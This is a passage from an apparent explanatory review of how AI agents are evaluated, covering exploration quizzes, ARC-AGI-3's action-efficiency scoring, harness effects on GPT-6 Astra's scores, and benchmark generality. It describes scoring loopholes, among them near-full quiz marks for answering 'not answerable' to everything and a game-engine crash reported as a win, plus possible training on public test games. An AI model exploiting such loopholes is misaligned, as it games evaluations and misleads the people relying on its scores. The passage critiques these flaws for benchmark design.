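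The models also used very different amounts of computing, even with equal numbers of probes. Claude Opus 5 used 11.59 million tokens in its best AlienCode run, while Grok 4.6 used 0.50 million. Models that used more tokens didn't always score higher. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 10.85 million and scored 59.5%, below Grok's 69.0%.

### Quizzing agents about their environment

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' knowledge separately from their performance by quizzing them after their tasks. Its method, Task2Quiz, uses 30 text-based buildings with locked doors, containers and keys. An agent first attempts tasks that together cover every room and object it can reach. It then answers questions about where things are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether a box is locked. The software has a complete record of the building,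 so it can mark the answers without a human or AI judge.

The table shows the results for agents that kept the full record of what they had done.

| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

Qwen3-32B completed the fewest tasks but did best on the quiz. Liu and colleagues conclude that doing is different from knowing. They also found that GLM-4.6 completed every task in the small buildings but far fewer in the large ones, while its quiz score changed much less.

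The marking scheme may also explain Qwen's result. The software changes the correct answer to "not answerable" if the agent couldn't have seen the evidence, since it would be unfair to ask about a room the agent never entered. By the published formula, these questions still count towards the score. An agent that stood still and answered "not answerable" to everything would therefore get nearly full marks, which a fair environment shouldn't allow. An agent that fails its tasks early may see less of the building and benefit in the same way. A version of Qwen with an added memory system got the highest quiz score, 60.3%, but completed only 18.3% of the tasks, which is consistent with this explanation.

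The marking scheme also complicates the claim by Liu and colleagues that too little exploration is the main weakness. All four models did worst on questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked, which an agent can learn only by trying to open it. But an agent that never tried should lose no points for answering that it doesn't know. Some of the errors may therefore come from guessing.

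Reporting two numbers would solve most of this. The share of questions that became answerable would measure how much the agent explored, and its accuracy on those questions would measure how well it understood and remembered what it saw.

### Handing the notes to a fixed second agent

A quiz covers facts that its designer considers important, some of which may be useless for the agent's work. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye and colleagues measured usefulness directly by having Qwen3-4B attempt tasks with each explorer's notes. Since Qwen3-4B attempted the tasks every time, differences in its success must come from the notes.

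Using a strong explorer also shows whether the second agent can use good notes. When Qwen3-4B explored for itself and then used its own notes, its success rate fell. That result alone doesn't show whether it explored badly or used the notes badly. But it improved with Claude Opus 4.5's notes, so it could use good ones.

Across seven explorers and three environments, the notes helped in only five of the 21 combinations. In all five, the explorer had found more than half of the checkpoints that Ye and colleagues use to measure coverage. In the other 16, it had found less than 39%, and the notes lowered the success rate. Incomplete notes may be worse than none because the second agent relies on them. After only ten steps of exploration, the notes reduced success even when they came from a model trained to explore.

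But the five successes all came from Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.1, which may also write clearer notes than the small models, so the experiment can't separate what an explorer discovered from how well it described the discovery. An evaluator could separate the two by also giving the second agent the raw record of the exploration, or by having one model write the notes for every explorer.

Training results offer some evidence that exploring is a separate skill. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to complete tasks, it succeeded 73.9% of the time without exploring first and 73.5% with its own notes from exploring. When they alternated this training with practice in free exploration, rewarded by coverage, the figures were 77.2% and 79.5%. Exploration practice therefore improved the model's performance even when it didn't explore first, and made its notes useful.

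None of these gains shows that exploring first was worth the extra steps. The agents with notes benefited from up to 100 steps in the environment that the agents without notes didn't get. To test whether it helps to use some of a fixed number of steps for exploration, an evaluator should give both agents the same total.

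## ARC-AGI-3: what its scores measured

An agent allowed to explore before its actions are counted can look better than one that isn't, so a test on unfamiliar tasks should count exploration too. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of video games without instructions, counts every action from the agent's first contact with a game. In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the games the organisers use for official tests. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

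### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions, describes the benchmark's games in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears as a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On its turn, the agent presses a key, selects a cell or undoes its last move, and nothing changes until it acts. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the agent has learned.

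The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless beyond a few basics, such as the fact that objects persist and that some pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

The ARC-AGI-3 report lists four components of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and a single score covers all four. Exploration means acting to obtain information, which is search. Modelling means turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next, and it produces adaptation if the agent then plays better. Goal-setting means working out what counts as winning, which takes both search and feedback. Planning and execution is rule use, with rules the agent found itself.

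ARC Prize divided the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The public games are easier and share few mechanics with the others. ARC Prize excludes public-game scores from its official leaderboard. To show that a high score on the public games can mean little, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves.

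### How people did

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt. In total, 486 people tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved. Half of the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people in ten solved each one, and a typical person might not solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

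### The action-efficiency formula

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the agent's actions on each level with a human baseline. To find the baseline, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle one. For level *l*, let *h*ₗ be this baseline and *a*ₗ the agent's number of actions. The level score is

Sₗ = min(1.15, (*h*ₗ / *a*ₗ)²)

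and a level the agent doesn't complete scores 0. The formula printed in the technical report applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the report's text gives a maximum of 115%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, use the version above, which agrees with the text.

Later levels count for more. If the agent completes the first *k* of *n* levels, its score for the game is

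E = min(Σₗ₌₁ᵏ *l* / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ *l*, Σₗ₌₁ᵏ *l* Sₗ / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ *l*)

The first term limits the score to the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose an agent plays a game with five levels and fails the last one:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.15 (limited from 4) | 1.15 |
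| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.9 and the weights to 15, so the agent gets 32.7% for the game. This is below the limit for completing four levels, which is 10/15, or 66.7%. The limit would affect an agent that quickly completed the first three levels and then failed. If it scored 1.15 on each, it would have 46%, which the limit would reduce to 40%.

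Squaring sharply lowers the scores of agents that rely on brute force. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for a level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. In official tests, ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level. The lowest possible score for an agent that completes every level is therefore 4%.

A low score can therefore mean that an agent failed to complete games or that it completed them slowly. For example, an agent scores 25% if it completes every game using twice as many actions as the human baseline, or if it matches that baseline in a quarter of the games and completes nothing in the rest.

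The pseudonymous commentator momom2 objects that the formula guarantees a high human score, penalizes anything below it, and is nearly a yes-or-no measure of whether a system matches the best humans. The first part is fair, since 100% is a baseline ARC Prize set, not an average that people achieved. But models have since scored 7.8%, 30.2% and 62.7% on the semi-private games, so the measure does distinguish between levels of performance below the baseline, though it is much less informative above it.

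### Optimal and first playthroughs

ARC Prize also records an optimal playthrough, its estimate of the fewest actions needed by a player who already understands the game. It compares this with the best first playthrough, which adds up the fewest actions any tester needed on each level. The difference represents the actions people spent exploring and learning the rules.

Suppose someone who knows a level finishes it in 20 actions, the best first-time player takes 35, and an agent takes 70. The first-time player used 15 extra actions to learn the level. The agent used 50 extra actions, but some of them may have been spent following a bad plan after it had understood the rules. Finding out how many would require an open-book condition, in which the agent plays with the complete rules. The official test has no such condition, so we can't tell from the score whether an agent is poor at search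 or at using rules.

The human gap is also approximate. The best first playthrough combines the fastest results of different people, some of whom were probably lucky, so it understates what a typical person spends on learning.

### The 2025 preview

ARC Prize tested the format in July and August 2025 with three public and three private games, and invited developers to enter agents. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) acknowledges that some of the games were too easy to beat by random search. The table shows results on the private games.

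| Agent | Method | Levels | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Predicts which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Maps the screens it has visited | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Maps the screens it has visited | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes programs | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

StochasticGoose, the winner, used a small neural network that learned during play which actions had any effect. In one public game it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned what was clickable. This is adaptation, but the agent still relied on chance to find the actions that won.

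The third agent in the table didn't learn at all, and it never worked out what the game was about. Its developer and two colleagues describe the method in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025). The program divides the screen into single-colour regions and ranks them by how much they look like buttons. It records every screen it reaches and every action it has tried there. If the current screen has a promising untried action, the program tries it. Otherwise it takes the shortest known route to a screen that has one.

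A bug sometimes trapped the official entry in a loop. In the developers' full-length runs, the method completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels, 16 in the private games and 14 in the public ones. Each run could last eight hours, which allowed up to 96,000 actions per game. With 4,000 actions per game, the method completed 19 levels. On the private games, random play with 4,000 actions per game completed six levels, one more than the language-model agent Fluxonian.

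Fluxonian nevertheless had the second-highest score in the table. It completed fewer than half as many levels as the graph-based agent but used less than a twentieth of the actions. Counting completed levels rewards exhaustive search, whereas agents score well on action efficiency by finding the answer quickly. Neither result is much evidence of what language models can do now, since Fluxonian used GPT-4.1.

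The graph method also assumes that an action taken from the same screen always has the same result, and that the screen shows everything that matters. The first assumption is true of the games ARC Prize had released, but the second fails on a late level of one of them, where the player sees only part of the game. Rudakov and colleagues note that the method would fail in games with chance or hidden information. It also struggled on later levels where the number of possible screens was very large.

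### Changes to the games and the score

ARC Prize screened the games in the full benchmark with random play. A program played up to a million random moves in each game, and the designers required that it beat no level after the first. They also mapped the possible states of levels to estimate how often random play would win, and set a limit of once in 10,000 attempts. They tolerate lucky wins on first levels. Random play wins the first level of *ls20*, a preview game, once in 355 attempts.

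To keep the games different from one another, the designers looked for a single program that could solve two of them. If that program was less than half as long as separate programs for each game combined, the games were probably too similar.

ARC Prize revised the scoring soon after the launch. In March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 1.0 to 1.15, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It also updated several games.

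ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. With such a strict baseline, one unlucky choice early in a level could dominate a player's score. And a player who missed the baseline on one level finished below 100% even after easily beating it on all the others, because the extra efficiency added nothing to the score.

The new baseline can raise scores a lot. If the second-best player needed 20 actions and the median player 28, an agent that took 40 would score 49% on that level instead of 25%. But the change can't explain much of the later progress, because models completed very little at launch.

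### Can trivial strategies win the public games?

In May 2026, Keong Han Liew argued in *Explore Before You Solve* that an agent could win all 25 public games without intelligent exploration. According to Liew, a single blind action wins ten of them and one action repeated 50 to 200 times wins eight, which would mean that ARC Prize's screening had failed.

The paper never establishes that "solved" means completing a whole game. The public games have six to ten levels, and a single action can complete at most one level. But the paper gives each solved game a score of 1.3225, which is 1.15 squared and the most the report's printed formula allows for one level. Its exploring agent solved four of the 25 games, and 4 × 1.3225 / 25 gives exactly its reported score of 0.2116, or about 21%. Under the official rules, completing only the first level of a six-level game earns at most 1/21, or 4.8%,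 for that game, so four such results would give a total score below 1% over all 25 games.

Liew's own baseline also casts doubt on the claim. An agent that made 200 random moves per game solved none of the 25 games. If each of those ten games had one action out of seven that won immediately, the agent would have had a 79% chance of winning at least one of them on its first move.

A software fault may account for some of the wins. Liew found that selecting a cell without giving coordinates crashed the game engine, and that one version of the software reported the crash as a win in 18 games. This is why the paper counts 18 games in which pressing one action would beat its exploring agent. Liew excluded deliberate uses of the crash from the scores. But in one game that the agent solved in every run, the software logged an error immediately before the win in all four runs checked.

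The paper is therefore good evidence of a bug, and perhaps of some easy opening levels, but it doesn't show that trivial strategies can complete the public games. To show that, Liew would have to publish how many levels each strategy completes in a version of the software without the bug.

### The results of 2026

The table lists the main results by model, harness and set of games.

| Model | Harness | Public set | Semi-private set |
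|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | – | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's memory settings | 38.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | – | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's AVO | 100% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 58.7% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Schema | 99.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | – | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's adapter | – | 99.9% |

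Progress was slow at first. Opus 4.6 led at launch in March, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported still only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The large increases came between July and September.

Two scores show a difference between models only if both models played the same set of games with the same harness. The Decoder wrote in the summer that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol had played the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 had played the harder semi-private games with the standard harness. In the one comparison where the games and harness match, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol scored 7.8%.

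### OpenAI's two memory settings

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. Each reply carries over to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes. OpenAI examined Sol's games and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and had to interpret the game again after each action. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

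OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarises a long record. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as many tokens. The model's weights were the same, so the new settings must have caused the improvement, apart from any random variation between runs.

This jump mainly concerns one tested ability, keeping and using what the agent has already found. A model that loses its theory of the game after every move may test the same idea twice or abandon a good plan halfway. The standard score therefore also depends on how well a model writes notes for itself. OpenAI didn't publish a separate score for each setting, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

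OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as its products, because it trains its models with them. ARC Prize originally held that a minimal harness makes comparisons fairer and that future general systems shouldn't need special help. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet was receptive to OpenAI's result. The Decoder reports that he saw "a potential parity issue" in using different settings for different companies, but accepted the practice as long as evaluators report the settings and costs clearly.

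### Schema and the public games

Schema gives a model much more help than a longer memory would. The model writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far, uses it to search for a sequence of moves that should win, and carries out the moves one at a time. If a prediction is wrong, the harness stops and returns control to the model.

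Zeng and colleagues compared it with the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, which also let a model keep notes and run code. All these scores are for the public games.

| Model | Company's coding tool | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high reasoning | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

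These results are cleaner than those of the first release because each score comes from a single model and setting. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, from July, the team used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better score, which favours lucky runs.

The team removed or replaced parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They ran these tests with Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines and allowed 2,000 actions per game.

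| Version | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete Schema | 72.9% | – |
| No check against past observations | 62.3% | 10.6 |
| No search for a plan inside the program | 59.2% | 13.7 |
| Rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% | 14.1 |
| No check of predictions during play | 52.4% | 20.5 |

The records of play link some of these losses to particular abilities. On one level of *ls20*, the agent without planning had a program that correctly predicted all 252 observations up to that point, but it took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete version. It had found the rules it needed up to then but used them inefficiently.

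Checking predictions during play helps the agent adapt. On an earlier level, the version without this check assumed that it could reuse refuelling stations, but each worked only once. It took 42 more actions after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a wrong prediction within the same plan.

The exact order of the losses is less certain. In another study of ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), the scores from ten runs of one unchanged harness on 20 games had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. If Schema's scores varied that much, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, and a larger one on only ten games. The 20.5-point loss is probably real, but the other three are too close together to rank.

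Action efficiency doesn't measure how much an agent computes. ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, not reasoning or tool calls. In one example, Schema's search examined 795 different simulated states to find a plan of 15 moves. This brute-force search ran inside the agent's own program, so it used computing time but no actions. The score prevents an agent from winning by trying everything in the game itself. To see how much an agent computes, readers also need the cost of the run, which ARC Prize plots beside the scores on its leaderboard.

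### What 100% on the public set means

Several other harnesses have reached the maximum. According to Lehmann and Vahdati, AVO and the visual harness VISTA both report 100% with Opus 5. NVIDIA presents AVO as a general architecture for long-running agents. Lehmann and Vahdati's earlier project, Tycho, reached 100% with both Opus 5 and Sol. Models from the summer of 2026 could therefore learn and win every public game efficiently with the right software, but the same harnesses might not do as well on the semi-private games.

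Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the other games. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Developers who can see the games may unintentionally build in strategies that suit only some of them.

Results from another benchmark provide some evidence against this concern. Zeng and colleagues also tried Schema with GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning, Astra won 11 of the 21 public games with the basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum reasoning, it won 19 with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. Schema therefore helped outside ARC-AGI-3, but it helped less when the model could reason for longer.

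Agents with the maximum score can also differ in how many actions they use. With Schema, Fable 5 used 57% as many actions in total as the human baseline, but an agent that used 90% as many on every level would get 100% too.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private set and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It ran the model with its own standard harness and with OpenAI's "provider adapter", which keeps the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long records. The adapter contains no instructions about the games and resembles the settings OpenAI had used with Sol.

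| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, were measured at different reasoning levels. At the same level, the adapter added between 35.9 and 59.8 points, with the largest gain at the lowest level. In the standard harness, Astra may have needed the extra reasoning to reconstruct what it had worked out on earlier turns. With the adapter, all four scores are so close to the maximum that any benefit from more reasoning would hardly show.

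More reasoning also made the standard runs cheaper, because Astra completed games in fewer actions and so made fewer requests. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as short logical statements and invented its own notation to keep track of them. Schema requires a model to do something similar in code.

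### Does the improvement belong to the model or the harness?

Constantin (2026) argues in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the harness explains Astra's score. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness. She also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol used the standard harness. OpenAI later revised five figures from Astra's launch, but these were its own figures, not ARC Prize's scores.

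The warning is right, but the title overstates it. Changing the model from Sol to Astra in the standard harness raised the semi-private score from 7.8% to 62.7%. When both models could keep their reasoning, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private ones, which are harder. If the adapter alone were responsible for Astra's result, similar settings should have taken Sol much closer to 100%.

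OpenAI argues that discarding a model's reasoning handicaps it in a way its users never experience. On this view, 99.9% is the better measure of Astra, and 62.7% is its score when the harness interferes. This is persuasive for someone who will use the model through OpenAI's own software. The lower score is more useful to anyone who plans to run Astra in a simple harness of their own or wants to know how well it keeps notes.

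The increase can't be cleanly divided between the two causes, because a harness helps some models more than others. Lehmann and Vahdati had models write their own harnesses for the public games, then let some models play with harnesses that others had written. A good result needed both a capable player and a usable harness. The smaller models GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna did no better with harnesses written by Sol, so their own play limited their results. Sol scored close to zero with harnesses written by Claude Sonnet, so in that case the harnesses were the problem.

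Astra scored between 92.6% and 97.6% on games it hadn't used for development, using harnesses it had written itself. A strong model can thus write much of the harness that people would otherwise have to build. But models were less reliable at improving their harnesses. After two rounds of revision, the average score rose by 8.4 points on the five games used for feedback and by only 2.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4) on the other 20.

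Some of the model's share of the improvement could also come from familiarity with this kind of game. According to Zeng and colleagues, Opus 5's training data ends in May 2026 and Astra's in April, both after ARC Prize published the 25 public games in March. No model with an earlier cut-off had scored much above 20% in the standard harness, even on the public set. The newer models can't have learned the semi-private games from that release, but they could have trained on the public games or on imitations of them.

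ARC Prize believes that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct number-to-colour code, which its prompt never mentioned. There is no such evidence for Astra or Opus 5, and both are also stronger than their predecessors on many other tasks. Still, given the dates, it is unclear how much of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came from learning unfamiliar games faster and how much came from already being more familiar with these games.

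## From a high score to a claim of general robustness

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness, so even a near-perfect score describes a model only under particular conditions. People who deploy an agent usually want the broader claim that it is robust, meaning it will keep performing well when the environment, the opponent or the harness changes.

Suppose a customer-service agent completes 85% of the tasks in a benchmark, and an airline concludes that it will do about as well with real customers. That inference needs four premises:

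1. *The score reflects the intended ability.* This is false if an agent can pass many of the tasks by doing nothing.
2. *The ability isn't specific to the tested environment.* This is false if the agent has only learned the quirks of the benchmark's booking system.
3. *The conditions of use lie within the variation tested.* This is false if the airline's real system sometimes returns errors and the benchmark's never did.
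4. *No opponent is looking for weaknesses.* This is false if customers share tips for getting refunds they aren't entitled to.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% sure (0.9⁴) that all four are true. The agent may still do well if one of them is false, but its score is then much weaker evidence that it will.

### Skill, prior knowledge and experience

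The checks for a fair environment can show whether a score reflects skill at the tasks in the test, but not whether the agent would do well at new tasks. François Chollet of ARC Prize argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is weak evidence of how an agent would handle new tasks unless evaluators control for prior knowledge and experience. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, developers can give a system a high level of skill at one task without making it any better at learning the next.

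One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It beat top players after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It was also limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. In simplified form, the credit for reaching a given level of skill at a task is proportional to

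generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the measure averages this over a stated range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system's practice covered. If two agents reach the same level at a new game, one after a million practice games and the other after 50, their scores are equal, but the second agent is more likely to learn another game quickly.

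When a benchmark tests the same job an agent will be used for, it is reasonable to object that users care whether the agent can do the job, not how it learned to. An airline can be happy with an agent that needed a vast amount of practice, as long as the airline's booking system and policies stay the same. Chollet's argument matters once somebody uses the score to predict performance elsewhere.

Another objection is that nobody can calculate the formula's value for a real agent. Chollet defines its terms using algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No general procedure can compute that length. Outsiders also rarely know what data a company used to train its models. The formula is therefore more useful for designing tests than for scoring agents.

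Whether evaluators should discount all prior knowledge is also debatable, since broad knowledge may be what lets an agent cope with new tasks. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods et al., 2026) tests models on newly generated games so that they can't recall solutions, but deliberately lets them use general strategic knowledge. This seems the better approach for most claims about how an agent will perform in use. A test should exclude knowledge of its own tasks but allow any knowledge the agent will still have when people rely on it.

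### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is the best evidence that their abilities aren't specific to one environment. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories.

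Researchers use principal component analysis and factor analysis to look for a few dimensions that could account for such a pattern. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. With twelve unrelated benchmarks and many models, it would capture about a twelfth of the variation, or 8%. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), it captured 79.4%, equivalent to the variation in 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks. In random data, it captured the equivalent of less than 1.8 benchmarks 95% of the time.

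Other analyses support this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a single index, built from 39 benchmarks, that predicts models' scores on the individual benchmarks well.

A new model that leads on most existing benchmarks will probably also do well on another benchmark of a similar kind, which supports a claim of generality.

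### What a shared factor leaves open

A shared factor describes differences between models, so it can't show that any one model is equally good at everything. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on one benchmark and 5, 6 and 7 on another. The correlation is perfect even though all three are bad at the second benchmark, because a weakness that every model shares doesn't affect the correlation.

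The correlation also depends on which models the analysis includes. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering a long period will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. An invented example shows how large this effect can be:

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Older model 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Older model 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Newer model 1 | 80 | 90 |
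| Newer model 2 | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, the correlation between scores on A and B is 0.96. But within each generation, the model that is better on A is worse on B. Someone who chose between the two newer models by their scores on A would therefore pick the one that is worse on B.

If the dominant factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores, predicting a benchmark score from it still leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.794), or about 0.45 standard deviations. That is about 9 points on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Epoch AI found a pattern in the remaining variation, a second dimension that it called "Claudiness" because it distinguishes Claude models from others.

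The choice of benchmarks also matters. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for rating what tasks demand of a model, argues that factor analysis can reveal the structure of ability only if the tests are diverse enough. It notes that one study of language models found three factors and another found only one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* interprets the single factor it found partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. If so, high scores on many of these benchmarks may be little better evidence of generality than high scores on a few.

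Direct tests of transfer have had mixed results. Agents' ranks in the two worlds of *ExplorationBench* correlated at only 0.35. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Claude Sonnet 5 learned less than half as fast when a game's details changed but its underlying rule stayed the same.

### GENSTRAT: new games on demand

GENSTRAT tests transfer on a larger scale. It generates two-player card games with betting and hidden information by randomly combining cards, auctions, betting rounds and special rules. In one game, each player holds three of eight cards and may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. A pair of jacks adds three points to a hand, and each king subtracts three.

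Shadarevian and colleagues rejected games that were unbalanced or badly formed, such as games where one seat won more than 65% of decided deals under random play. That left 2,000 of 12,351 candidates, and they chose 50 that differed from one another as much as possible. Twelve models then played 40,412 matches. Each pair of models played every deal twice with the seats swapped, and no memory carried over between deals.

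To estimate each model's strength α, Shadarevian and colleagues fitted the equation

*y* = α*ᵢ* − α*ⱼ* + error

to the matches, where *y* is the number of chips model *i* gained minus the number model *j* gained. The strengths sum to zero, so a positive value means better than the average of the twelve models. GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimate, +0.72 chips per game, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.94. GPT-5.4 had +0.64 and Llama 3.3 70B, in last place, −2.56.

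The ranking carried over well to new games. Its rank correlation was 0.96 with results on ten new betting games and 0.83 with those on ten generated games without betting. Shadarevian and colleagues also built six different kinds of games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.88 for each game and 0.95 for all six combined. It was still 0.90 after they controlled for the models' ratings on LMArena, a general leaderboard, although the interval was wide (0.34 to 1.00).

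These correlations mostly show that strong models beat weak ones in many kinds of game. They are less informative about models of similar strength. On the eight hardest games, the top six models were too close to rank.

Shadarevian and colleagues also split the variation in strength into a part due to models' overall level and a part due to particular models doing better or worse in particular games. The second part was about a third as large as the first. Without Llama, which was far behind the rest, it was about two-thirds as large, though that estimate is imprecise. The game may therefore matter nearly as much as the overall ranking when choosing between reasonably good models.

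Differences between models also grew with difficulty. The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips per game overall and 5.6 on the eight hardest games. That is 1.7 times the overall gap, or 1.35 times after adjusting for the harder games' higher stakes. Results had also influenced which games counted as hard, but the gap was still 5.2 chips on eight games chosen without using results, in which the best move depends heavily on what happens later in the deal. Two models that look similar on easy games could therefore perform quite differently on harder ones.

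In a separate experiment, Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against fixed programs and sometimes told them the program's strategy. They scored results on five games from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without knowing the strategy and 1.02 when it knew it (scores above 1 are due to chance). Llama scored 0.53 either way. GPT-5.4 therefore fell short against an unknown program because it didn't know the strategy, while Llama couldn't use the strategy even when told what it was.

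### Changing rules and unreliable signals

All the rules in GENSTRAT are explicit and stay the same during a game, but deployed agents may face faulty tools and unannounced changes. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) presents a game that combines several such problems.

The agent moves around a grid and sees only the 5 × 5 area around it. It must collect three keys and leave through a door. Some tiles follow a hidden rule. If the agent has plenty of energy, using one produces a key half the time, but if the agent is low on energy and uses one next to a hazard, it creates another hazard. The agent can use energy to see further or to reveal hidden cells.

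Up to 20% of the cells the agent sees may be wrong, and up to 10% of its moves fail at random. Conditions such as the weather can change every 25 steps, and the agent may jump to another place every 50 steps. After 100 steps, its actions become less reliable or more expensive. Five models played 50 games on each grid size with all these disturbances active. The table shows the percentage of games they won.

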